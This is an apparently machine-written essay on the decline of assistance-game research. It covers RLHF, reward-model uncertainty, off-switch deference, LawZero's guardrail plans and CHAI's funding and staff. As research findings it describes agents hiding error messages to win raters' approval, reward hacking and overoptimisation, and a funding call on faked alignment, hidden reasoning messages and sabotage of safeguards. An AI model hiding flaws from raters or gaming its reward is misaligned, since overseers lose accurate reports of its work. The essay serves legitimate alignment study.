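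Others looked for faults in RLHF. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, studied raters who cannot see everything the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, summarised its finding that RLHF can lead a system to present work with hidden flaws as if it were sound.

Suppose a coding agent's attempts fail 30% of the time, and a rater who takes a clean log as proof of success gives 1 point for a log without errors and 0 for a log with errors. An agent that leaves its error messages visible scores 0.7 on average, while one that suppresses them scores 1 every time. Training will favour suppression, even though it doesn't improve the work. The reward model may have learned the rater's preferences perfectly and still give the wrong incentive, because her preferences depend on what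 she believes happened.

*AssistanceZero* treats this as a reason to prefer assistance games, in which the machine's success depends on the true reward instead of the rating, removing the incentive to win approval for its own sake. But Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Scott Emmons and others which found that, when neither the human nor the machine has complete information, a machine in an assistance game can also have reasons to interfere with what the human sees.

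*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines a different problem, "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. Suppose answer A is worth 1 unit more than answer B to 60% of raters, but 10 units less to the other 40%, who find it harmful. On average, A is worth 3.4 units less than B. But if every rater votes for the answer she prefers, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it the higher score.

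They proved that ordinary preference learning combines the preferences of such hidden groups by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives, regardless of how strongly people feel. Raters may therefore gain by misreporting their preferences, a problem the Berkeley group had already found in assistance games with many people. As a remedy, they trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, since a wide range can reveal disagreement that an average hides.

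This line of research kept several ideas from the earlier theory, including a hidden reward, an explicit model of how people give evidence about it, and attention to what happens when that model is wrong. It applied them to the method companies were using, so a count of papers on assistance games misses this work. Some researchers seem to have changed the method they studied more than the questions they asked. Cassidy Laidlaw, for example, later led the work on *AssistanceZero*.

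### Training after 2022

Developers soon simplified RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several methods that no longer need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from 2024, needs no comparisons, only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable. These methods are simpler to run but further from structured inference, because they have no separate reward function that anyone could inspect or be uncertain about.

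Developers also replaced some of the human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers according to a written list of principles, and used its choices to train the reward model for harmlessness. For harmlessness, people now wrote the principles instead of making thousands of individual judgments. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model how much reinforcement learning could improve a model on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. By 2026 developers commonly combined both techniques with human ratings, which remained useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that no program can check.

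When a task is checked automatically, the developer writes tests that serve as the reward function, and the machine maximises the reward. Assistance games were meant to replace this arrangement. It works well when the tests capture everything the user wants. If they leave something out, the machine has no incentive to ask about it, whereas an assistant in an assistance game would have to learn from the user what the tests should be.

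These changes partly test whether RLHF itself kept researchers away from structured inference. If human ratings had been the main obstacle, assistance games should have gained ground as developers relied less on ratings. But only a handful of papers on the games appeared in 2025, and the techniques that partly replaced human ratings need even less inference about people than RLHF does. The test is imperfect because human ratings are still widely used, but it suggests that RLHF succeeded mainly because it gave developers an easily obtained training signal for large networks, and that other such signals would also have drawn them away from assistance games.

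## Can a deep network hold the uncertainty that the off-switch argument needs?

In the off-switch argument, a robot has a reason to wait only while it is unsure what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game with robots that learn from a person's choices, and again found that a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about that person's utility. The robot therefore needs a posterior over reward functions that it can compute and that gives the true reward function some probability. An RLHF reward model usually gives one score per output and has no posterior. Researchers have been trying to add one, or something close to it, since 2017.

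### Why exact inference fails

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a candidate reward function R:

P(R | choices) = P(choices | R) × P(R) / Σ P(choices | R′) × P(R′)

P(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R, and P(choices | R) is the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choices. The denominator sums over every candidate R′. The earlier coffee example had two candidates, so the sum had two terms.

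The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the speed, cost and tidiness of a job, and each weight can take ten values, two features give 100 candidates. Ten features, the number in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, give 10 billion, and twenty give 10²⁰. For each candidate, the machine also has to calculate how good each of the person's options would have been, because Boltzmann rationality turns those values into probabilities. If that took a thousandth of a second per candidate, a single update would take 116 days with ten features and about three billion years with twenty.

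A neural network has weights instead of a short list of features, and a fairly small reward model has about 400 million of them. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 120 million digits.

Researchers assume a convenient shape for the posterior or take samples from it, rather than list every possibility. Benavoli and colleagues assumed a shape in modelling a person who cares how much butter is in her risotto. Their robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and narrows it using first eight and then thirty comparisons between recipes. Even with one ingredient, the exact posterior is lopsided, and they replaced it with a symmetric approximation to derive their results. The comparisons show only the order of her preferences. Two curves that rank every recipe alike fit the data equally well, so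 the sizes of the gains and losses come partly from the prior. An off-switch robot needs those sizes because it compares averages.

Acting on the posterior is a second difficulty. The machine's belief state changes each time the human acts, so a good plan has to account for its later belief states. If she has five possible actions at each step, her behaviour can lead to 5 different belief states after one step, 25 after two and almost 10 million after ten. Each is a complete distribution over the candidates, and the machine needs a good action for every one. In Chan's assistive bandits, where the human is still learning, the machine also needs a distribution over what she might believe.

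Rohin Shah gave this difficulty as a reason for not working on such algorithms. He wrote in an online comment that they rely on "explicit probability distributions over high-dimensional reward spaces", for which researchers lack great techniques, and that he expected human-level AI to arrive before those techniques. He did not consider the difficulty a fundamental safety problem with assistance games. Chan and Hadfield-Menell named much the same obstacle. The three had been colleagues at Berkeley, so their accounts are not fully independent, but Chan had encountered the problem in his own project, while Shah was predicting how AI would develop.

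Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2016 that their converted problem could still be very hard, so the difficulty could also have contributed to the decline. But it cannot alone explain the timing of the slowdown, because the problem was no harder in 2020 than in 2016. By 2020 many researchers expected advanced AI to come from large networks, where explicit inference is least practical.

### Error bars for a network

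For a single off-switch decision, a robot needs only an estimate of how likely the proposed action is to be good or bad, and by how much, not the full posterior. A reward model that attached a well-calibrated error bar to each score would come close to providing this.

The most common way to get an error bar is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from different random weights, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The table shows invented scores from five models for two actions, on a scale where switching off is worth 0.

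| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the five models | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −1.5, 0.5, 2, 4, 5 |
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 2.35 |
| Value of deferring to a human who never errs | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A single reward model that scored both actions at 2.0 would not show the difference between them. The robot gains nothing by asking about action A, because every model scores it above zero. Asking about action B avoids the one case in five where it does harm.

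Human comparisons alone do not provide such a scale, because they determine only the gaps between scores. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores every answer ten points higher, which would make the ensemble seem very unsure for no good reason. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes a fix that researchers often overlook, which is to add a training term that pulls all scores towards zero. An off-switch robot would also need its zero to mean "switched off", so a designer might include doing nothing among the options that people compare.

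Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network. Dropout disables a random part of the network at each training step. If developers leave it on after training and run the same answer through the network several times, the scores vary, and the variation serves as the error bar.

The Laplace approximation starts from the best weights that training found and fits a bell curve around them. The curve is narrow where a small change in the weights would fit the comparisons much worse, and wide where it would make little difference. A full version for 400 million weights would need a table with 160 quadrillion entries, so researchers usually apply the method only to a small part of the network, such as its last layer. The error bar for an answer is then

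√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Here z is the list of numbers the network uses to summarise the answer. H is a table that grows with each training comparison in which the two answers had different numbers. Suppose the two answers differed by one unit of some feature in 100 comparisons, and the prior adds 1 to H. An answer with one unit of that feature then has an error bar of 1/√101, or about 0.1. If no comparison had varied the feature, the error bar would be 1.

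Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust it to match the true posterior as closely as possible. Neural-network software already handles this kind of optimisation well. But a bell curve has only one peak. If a user either loves surprises or hates them, the true posterior may have two peaks, and the approximation will either cover one and miss the other or spread over the gap between them.

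### Tests on language models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained that copy on a random half of the data. Gleave, of UC Berkeley, did the work as an intern at DeepMind.

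The ensembles' predictions were well calibrated overall. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But a prediction of 60% can have two explanations. People may split 60 to 40 over the two summaries, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not change it. Or the model may have seen too few similar summaries to predict better, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A robot gains by consulting the human only if she has information it lacks, so the off-switch argument depends on epistemic uncertainty.

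Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts its error. They trained a model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could calculate an ensemble's error on each pair of summaries. Disagreement predicted the error poorly, with a correlation of 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 models and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error.

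They also used the ensembles to choose which comparisons to learn from. From 16 random pairs of summaries, they selected the one that the ensemble predicted would be most informative, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. The ensemble learned no faster than a model trained on random pairs. Christiano and colleagues had found a similar method helpful in around three-quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks, where they trained the networks from scratch.

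Gleave and Irving suspected that the problem arose because all the members of an ensemble came from one pretrained model and so tended to make the same mistakes. Pretraining allows a reward model to learn from relatively few comparisons, but if they were right, it also makes the model's ignorance harder to detect. Extrapolating from their results, they thought that ensembles of thousands of models might be enough. They had studied only summaries and warned that other tasks might give different results.

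Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success with a different use of ensembles. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its reward-model score while its answers get worse. To measure it cheaply, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in the main experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels.

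Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in two cautious ways. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average. Action B in the table scores −1.5 under the first rule and −0.75 under the second, if half the variance is subtracted. Action A scores 1.8 and 1.99, so both rules favour it.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither rule led to overoptimisation. With the flipped labels, ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

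Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using mostly human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

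This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion, and so do the results for ensembles. In summarisation, the summaries picked by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

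Even the best ensembles fail to prevent some faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues used them to train a helpful assistant, the share of its answers in list form rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances for error. The ensembles did not prevent any of this because all their members gave these outputs high scores.

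Their explanation was that ensembles are good at spotting close calls but underestimate uncertainty about examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards such examples, where all the reward models may be wrong in the same way. They thought Monte Carlo dropout might fail similarly. A robot that defers when its reward models disagree would have no reason to defer when they all make the same error.

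Compute is another problem, because a diverse ensemble repeats pretraining, the most compute-intensive step, for each member. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three separate final layers did about as well as three full models. This takes much less compute, but the three layers share the rest of the network and probably many of its mistakes.

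### Where the methods stand in 2026

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of lightly modified language models, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Laplace approximation of the last layer. The largest language model had 32 billion parameters, but the computational demands of dropout and the ensemble of modified models limited those two methods to 4 billion. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets.

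The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident. The study did not test the error bars in reinforcement learning, where policies tend to find answers that a reward model misjudges.

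*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes current reward models as still giving a single score with no sign of its reliability. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief and practical tip and gets four answers. A helpful answer scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords wrongly scores 20 and lifts the group's average to 9. The training method rewards answers for beating the average, so it discourages the helpful answer and strongly reinforces the bad one.

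They consider ensembles too computationally demanding to run during this kind of training. Their reward model instead predicts a range for each score. They check the width of these ranges against data held back from training, and give less weight to answers with wide ranges. They report less reward hacking and better answers on three datasets. However, the mathematical guarantee for the ranges assumes that new answers resemble the held-back ones, and this becomes less true as training continues. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles.

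A predicted range may also not measure the right kind of uncertainty. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, reward models that predict a spread of scores capture ambiguity in the human data. Bayesian reward models, which keep a posterior over their weights, capture the model's ignorance. If people disagree about a joke, the first type of model should give it a wide range however many people have rated it, and asking another person would teach the machine little.

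Results in small environments are better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), an agent gives less weight to rewards when its ensemble's predictions differ or its human ratings vary, which reduced reward hacking by 93.6% in simple grid worlds. Researchers could already solve assistance games in grid worlds, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a large language model.

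### Being uncertain and deferring

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up space on her computer. The agent may be 99% sure that deleting a certain folder would free 40 gigabytes. If it is right about 99% of such predictions, it is calibrated about facts. It may still be uncertain about the objective, because it is unsure whether she wants to keep the old photos in the folder. Whether it asks her before deleting them is a question of behaviour. An agent that does well on one of these may still fail at the others.

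Gleave and Irving's ensembles predicted people's choices with reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, but their uncertainty estimates were a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Good calibration can therefore mislead. In the extreme case, a model gives the first answer in every pair a 50% chance of being better. If the first answer is better half the time, the model is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about what people like.

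An agent that is unsure of the objective can still refuse to defer, for example if it expects the human to make too many mistakes. Agents can also defer without any uncertainty, because their designers hard-coded an obedience rule or because training rewarded them for stopping on request. So when a chatbot stops as told, that is weak evidence that it represents uncertainty about what its user wants.

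Most of the methods tested on reward models use uncertainty for something other than deference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for instance, has a system generate several answers, subtract an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score, and choose the answer with the highest adjusted score. A cautious rule like this lowers action B's score in the table from 2.0 to −0.75, so the system avoids it. An off-switch robot with the same five scores would value proposing action B at 2.3, because the human can reject it if it is bad. The cautious system never asks her, so neither of them learns whether she would have liked action B.

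In RLHF, the uncertainty may also be lost before the system is released. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* criticises earlier work for modelling uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward, then discarding it while training the policy. Pan and colleagues use this uncertainty to train the policy, but the finished policy does not necessarily represent it. To apply the off-switch argument after release, developers would have to keep the reward model running alongside the policy or train the policy to represent the uncertainty.

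### What better computation would not fix

Even a machine that could apply Bayes' rule exactly to any number of reward functions would go wrong if the true one was missing. Suppose a machine considers only whether its user cares about speed or cost, when she actually cares about safety. If the speed hypothesis gives each of her choices a probability of 60% and the cost hypothesis gives it 50%, then after 50 choices the odds favour speed by about 9,000 to 1. The machine has calculated correctly, yet it is almost certain of a false hypothesis. With less data it would have been less certain and more likely to defer.

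Milli and colleagues found that a missing feature could make a robot too ready to disobey, and deep networks have a version of this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that some methods account only for uncertainty from the limited number of human comparisons and ignore uncertainty about the representations that come from pretraining. For example, a Laplace approximation of the last layer can capture uncertainty about how much weight to give the features in the network's representation of an answer. If that representation leaves out something people care about, no weight corresponds to it, and the estimated uncertainty will not reflect the omission.

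A wrong model of the human causes similar trouble. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which people compared summaries 60,000 times and the resulting system copied the opening sentences of each article. Its creators thought that raters in a hurry had preferred copied sentences because they were easy to recognise as accurate. An exact Bayesian machine that assumed the raters' choices showed what they wanted would have become more certain, with every comparison, that people like copied text. To avoid this, it would need some prior idea that raters take shortcuts.

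More computing power would still help, because a machine could consider more reward functions and more models of human error. But the designers would have to think of the right ones or find a prior broad enough to include them.

### Beliefs without an explicit posterior

A network may also behave as if it had a posterior that nobody programmed. For example, a network could be trained on many simulated people from the coffee example, half of them coffee lovers and half tea lovers, to predict each person's next choice from her earlier ones. After she chooses coffee once, the probability that she chooses it again is 61%, and after two coffees it is 68%. To predict this well, the network has to calculate something equivalent to the 73% and 88% probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to her being a coffee lover. It doesn't need to be given a list of reward functions or a formula for updating their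 probabilities.

The robots that Chan and colleagues trained for their bandit problem worked on this principle, and AssistanceZero later trained a network to predict a user's goal directly. The exact methods that Shah found lacking may therefore be unnecessary if training leads the network to keep track of what the user might want.

Ordinary language-model training only partly encourages a deep network to represent uncertainty about what people want. Gleave and Irving note that a pretrained model's uncertainty is about the next word. Predicting what someone will write often involves inferring what she wants, but high confidence about the next word in a sentence about her wishes doesn't imply confidence about whether she would approve of a particular action. To get reliable estimates of what users want, a developer would have to train the model on many tasks with different hidden goals, and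 the estimates would be only as good as the real or simulated people in that training.

An implicit belief is also harder to check. An engineer can read an explicit posterior and see whether it gives a dangerous reward function zero probability. But she has to infer a network's beliefs from its behaviour or internal activity, and, as Shah argued, good behaviour in training does not reveal how a learned program reasons.

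### Bengio's cautious predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still hopes to build AI that is explicit about its uncertainty. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with about $30 million. He said that its planned "Scientist AI" would have "a sense of humility", and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* describes it as a system that gives the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definite answer.

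*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by Bengio's team, makes a mathematical case for the design. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system looks for hypotheses that explain as much as possible and uses them to estimate how likely events are. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. It also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The same approach to human ratings would distinguish "a rater liked this summary" from "this summary is good". The system that copied opening sentences failed to make that distinction.

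Bengio's Scientist AI keeps the idea that a machine should consider many explanations and be cautious when they conflict, but its uncertainty is about the world, including whether an action would cause harm. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about its own objective and learns it from a person. The Scientist AI has no such objective, and a separate guardrail blocks actions that are too risky.

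Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If explanations with a combined weight of 90% put the chance of harm at 0.1%, and another with a weight of 10% puts it at 30%, the weighted average is about 3.1% and the guardrail blocks the action. If the system's set of explanations had left out the second one, the estimate would be 0.1% and the action would go ahead. So this design, too, depends on the set including the right explanation, and people still have to decide what counts as harm.

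LawZero has not yet shown that a large network can hold this uncertainty. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it monitors. LawZero therefore hopes to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay to train a system as large as the leading models.

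## Did funders and employers draw researchers elsewhere?

LawZero still needs funding for a full-scale test of its design, but CHAI had a large donor from the start. That donor increased its support just as the centre's work on assistance games was shrinking, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the decline. More plausibly, new funding in the field favoured work on large neural networks, or other jobs drew away the researchers who developed the theory.

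### The grants to CHAI

CHAI's main donor was the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* reports that it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years, awarded in January 2021. The average therefore rose from about $1.1 million a year to about $2.4 million.

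The renewal figure dates from an update in April 2024, so the original sum may have been smaller, though probably not by much. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million by June 2022, which leaves about $11.5 million after the 2016 grant. The same page lists two other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds with more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of what CHAI received from these three donors, so a change in its priorities could have had a large effect.

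More money came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an organisation that works with CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI a grant, probably in November 2019, to help it employ machine learning researchers and support CHAI. Open Philanthropy later made a grant for CHAI's own computing cluster, and then funded CHAI's interns.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
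| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching the centre |
| BERI | Probably November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers for one year and support for CHAI for two |
| CHAI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training |
| BERI | Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| BERI | After February 2022 | At least $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

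CHAI still had less money than Russell, its founder, had hoped for. He estimated in 2016 that a fully funded centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year, and the renewal covered only a third of that. He had other funders, including the Leverhulme Trust, which had promised about $1.5 million over ten years. The centre may therefore have had to choose between subjects even after 2021, but it had more money for the ones it chose.

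The centre was also free to choose its topics. Neither grant description mentions assistance games. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed topics that the centre "may focus on", including inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, goals that contain vague terms such as "health", and trade-offs between people. It gave the money mostly to build the field of AI safety, by making the subject easier to learn about, bringing in more researchers, and giving it a secure place in mainstream computer science.

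The grantmakers also forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among the grantmakers' technical advisers. The forecast did not depend on any particular theory. By these standards, a student who learned about AI safety at CHAI and went on to study language models counted as a success.

Growing support for the centre is therefore weak evidence of growing support for the games. About one in fifteen of the publications in CHAI's 2020 list dealt with the games. If spending had followed the same proportion, about $74,000 a year of the first grant would have gone to them. After the budget doubled, a share of one in thirty would have provided the same amount.

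Some of the extra money made deep learning easier at CHAI. A computing cluster helps much more with training networks than with proving theorems about off switches. But researchers can also train networks to play assistance games, as Chan had done for his bandit problem, so better equipment did not in itself push anyone away from the subject.

The renewal's five years ended around January 2026. CHAI was still active that spring, and *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes a retreat for about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers. The workshop doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving renewed its support, since other donors could have paid for it. Whatever happened to the grant in 2026 came too late to explain a fall in output around 2020.

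### The 2021 call for deep learning projects

Funders can change a field without cutting anybody's grant if they attach new money to particular methods. In 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems* offered money to researchers in universities, in companies or working alone. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote its introduction, set a normal limit of $1 million over two years. They explained that the call was about scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. It covered four directions:

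- measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward;
- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge;
- interpretability;
- truthful and honest AI, meaning systems that avoid falsehoods and accurately report what they believe.

Assistance games come closest to the second direction. Cotra, who described it for applicants, worried that people would approve harmful actions too complicated to understand, such as financial contracts that amount to theft. She wanted ways to give good feedback in such cases, for example by having non-experts evaluate legal or medical advice. She was especially interested in projects that fine-tuned GPT-3 or another large language model, and the funder offered to pay for access to OpenAI's models.

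A team could plausibly have applied for a grant to train GPT-3 to ask users what they meant, the approach taken in the 2022 workshop paper on assistance with language models. A faster algorithm for small assistance games, or a proof about an off switch controlled by a fallible person, would have been much harder to fit within the grants' scope. The terms also favoured work with early results, since recipients had to report every six months and could not renew their grants, though a team that did outstanding work might be invited to apply for a larger one.

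Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $16,604,737, awarded in April 2022, with the amount updated in May 2025. Of the 24 recipients it names, eight had projects on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on something else. If all the projects lasted two years, the funding came to about $8.3 million a year, around three and a half times CHAI's average under its renewed grant.

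Two of the recipients had close ties to CHAI. Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, received money for work on truthful and honest AI. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, one of the researchers named in CHAI's founding grant, received money for measuring and forecasting risks. People who knew about assistance games could therefore get substantial funding for other work, though neither grant is evidence that its recipient gave up a project on the games to get it.

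Research on honest AI also overlaps with research on assistance games. Beckstead and Bergal hoped that honest systems would report the consequences of their actions, so that people could give them better feedback. Hadfield-Menell's work on assistance games had long been about how people and machines exchange the information a machine needs to serve people well.

Open Philanthropy's call for deep learning projects came too late to have started the decline. Proposals were due in January 2022, more than a year after CHAI's output on the games had dropped. The funder had not turned against CHAI, either. According to Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator for the centre's renewal in January 2021, and he then helped to write the call. He seems to have been supporting deep learning projects in addition to CHAI's research.

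The grantmakers and the researchers may also have been responding to the same evidence. Shah had moved away from the games because he expected advanced AI to come from deep learning, and the call was based on the same expectation. If both groups reached this view independently because of GPT-3, the money reinforced a change already under way.

### The 2025 call

The next large call for proposals was broader but still mostly about language models. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, more than three times CHAI's five-year renewal grant. It divided the call into 21 research areas in five groups, and marked the areas it most wanted to fund and those where it would set a high bar.

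| Group | Favoured topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Inputs that make a model break its developers' rules; tests of safeguards against a model bent on sabotage; models with deliberately hidden faults; new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour | Making models forget dangerous knowledge |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that fake good behaviour; hidden messages in a model's written reasoning | How models make choices; whether models can hide dangerous behaviour; models that exploit raters' mistakes |
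| Model transparency | Practical uses of a network's internal workings | Monitoring internal activity; finding the features a network represents; toy models; interpretability benchmarks; models that reason in plain text; more transparent designs (high bar) |
| Trust from first principles | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour | Theory of how networks generalise |
| Alternative approaches | None | Conceptual work on AI risk (high bar); new approaches to aligning superintelligence (high bar) |

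None of the summaries of these areas mentions assistance games, inverse reinforcement learning or a machine that is unsure what people want. Researchers could still have proposed some related work under the call. For example, the Berkeley studies of raters who see only part of what a machine does would have suited the topic of models that exploit raters' mistakes, though a proposal to replace human ratings with an assistance game would have fitted it less well.

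Such a proposal would have had a better chance as a new approach to aligning superintelligence, but it would still have faced obstacles. In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for entirely new research agendas, and the games were nine years old. Applicants had to make a strong case that their central problems were tractable, with some chance to test ideas against the real world. Open Philanthropy also preferred methods that might one day compete with language models in their use of computing power.

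Open Philanthropy warned that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals in this area, and encouraged applicants who could apply under another heading to do so. It was blunter about conceptual work, which it said has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Chan made much the same complaint about assistance games.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* left some room for unusual ideas. It offered planning grants of three or six months to people who wanted to develop a new approach into a full proposal, and it asked for only 300 words as a first step. But for a researcher who could propose a project on either assistance games or language models, assistance games were still the weaker choice.

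The list of topics probably mattered more because Open Philanthropy had few people to judge projects outside the list. Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety there, wrote in an online comment that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical funding over the previous year or two. He added that staff had been surprised by how few excellent projects they found ready to fund. His second remark makes it less likely that many good projects on assistance games were waiting for money, although researchers who expect a refusal often do not write a proposal.

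Other funders did not favour the games either. In October 2022 CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, supported by the US National Science Foundation. Russell said its purpose was to develop a research agenda for verifiable, well-founded AI systems, and many of the 51 attendees worked on subjects such as programming languages and control theory. Most academic computer scientists never depended on Open Philanthropy, so that donor's preferences cannot explain why few of them worked on assistance games before or after 2020.

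### Where the authors went

An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so students who arrived when CHAI opened in 2016 would have left in 2021 or 2022 whatever they thought of the theory. Their departures alone don't show that anyone abandoned it. Their later work, and whether new students replaced them, are better evidence.

| Researcher | Next post | Subjects around or after the move | Reason for changing subject |
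|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, 2021 | Preference learning, recommender systems, honest AI | None stated; he still recommended the theory as a guide |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind | Learning from human feedback | Training methods seemed more pressing |
| Lawrence Chan | Evaluation of AI systems | Language models | The games were hard to apply and not very fruitful |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | What data can reveal about a reward function; attacks on Go programs | None stated |
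| Michael Dennis | DeepMind | Coordination between agents | None stated |
| Anca Dragan | Stayed at Berkeley, and later joined Google DeepMind | Raters who see only part of what a machine does | None stated |

Hadfield-Menell's move was less of a loss than it first appears, even though he was the lead author on both founding papers. He was finishing his doctorate and had found a professorship, as Filan noted when he interviewed him in 2021, and an assistant professor can generally choose his own subjects. He also kept working with his old colleagues. Russell lists a 2022 paper on recommender systems that change their users' preferences, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and a Berkeley student, Micah Carroll. Three of the four people who wrote the original CIRL paper therefore worked together again on the 2022 paper.

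Such systems were an early proposed use of the theory, so the group's work was still close to it. Smitha Milli, who led the paper on obedient robots, made a similar move, and by 2023 she and Carroll were studying the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm.

Gleave also stayed close to the older questions. Around the time he left, he and Russell published a paper on partial identifiability in reward learning, the problem that several reward functions may fit the available data. The paper continues work that Armstrong and Mindermann began, but it is not about a machine that helps or defers to a person.

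Chan changed subject while he was still at CHAI. Russell's 2023 report includes him among the centre's graduate students, but the two papers it lists for him are about language models and deep learning. One compares language models with people at predicting the next word. Several of his co-authors came from outside the centre, though, and may have influenced him. The reasons he later gave were about the theory, not money.

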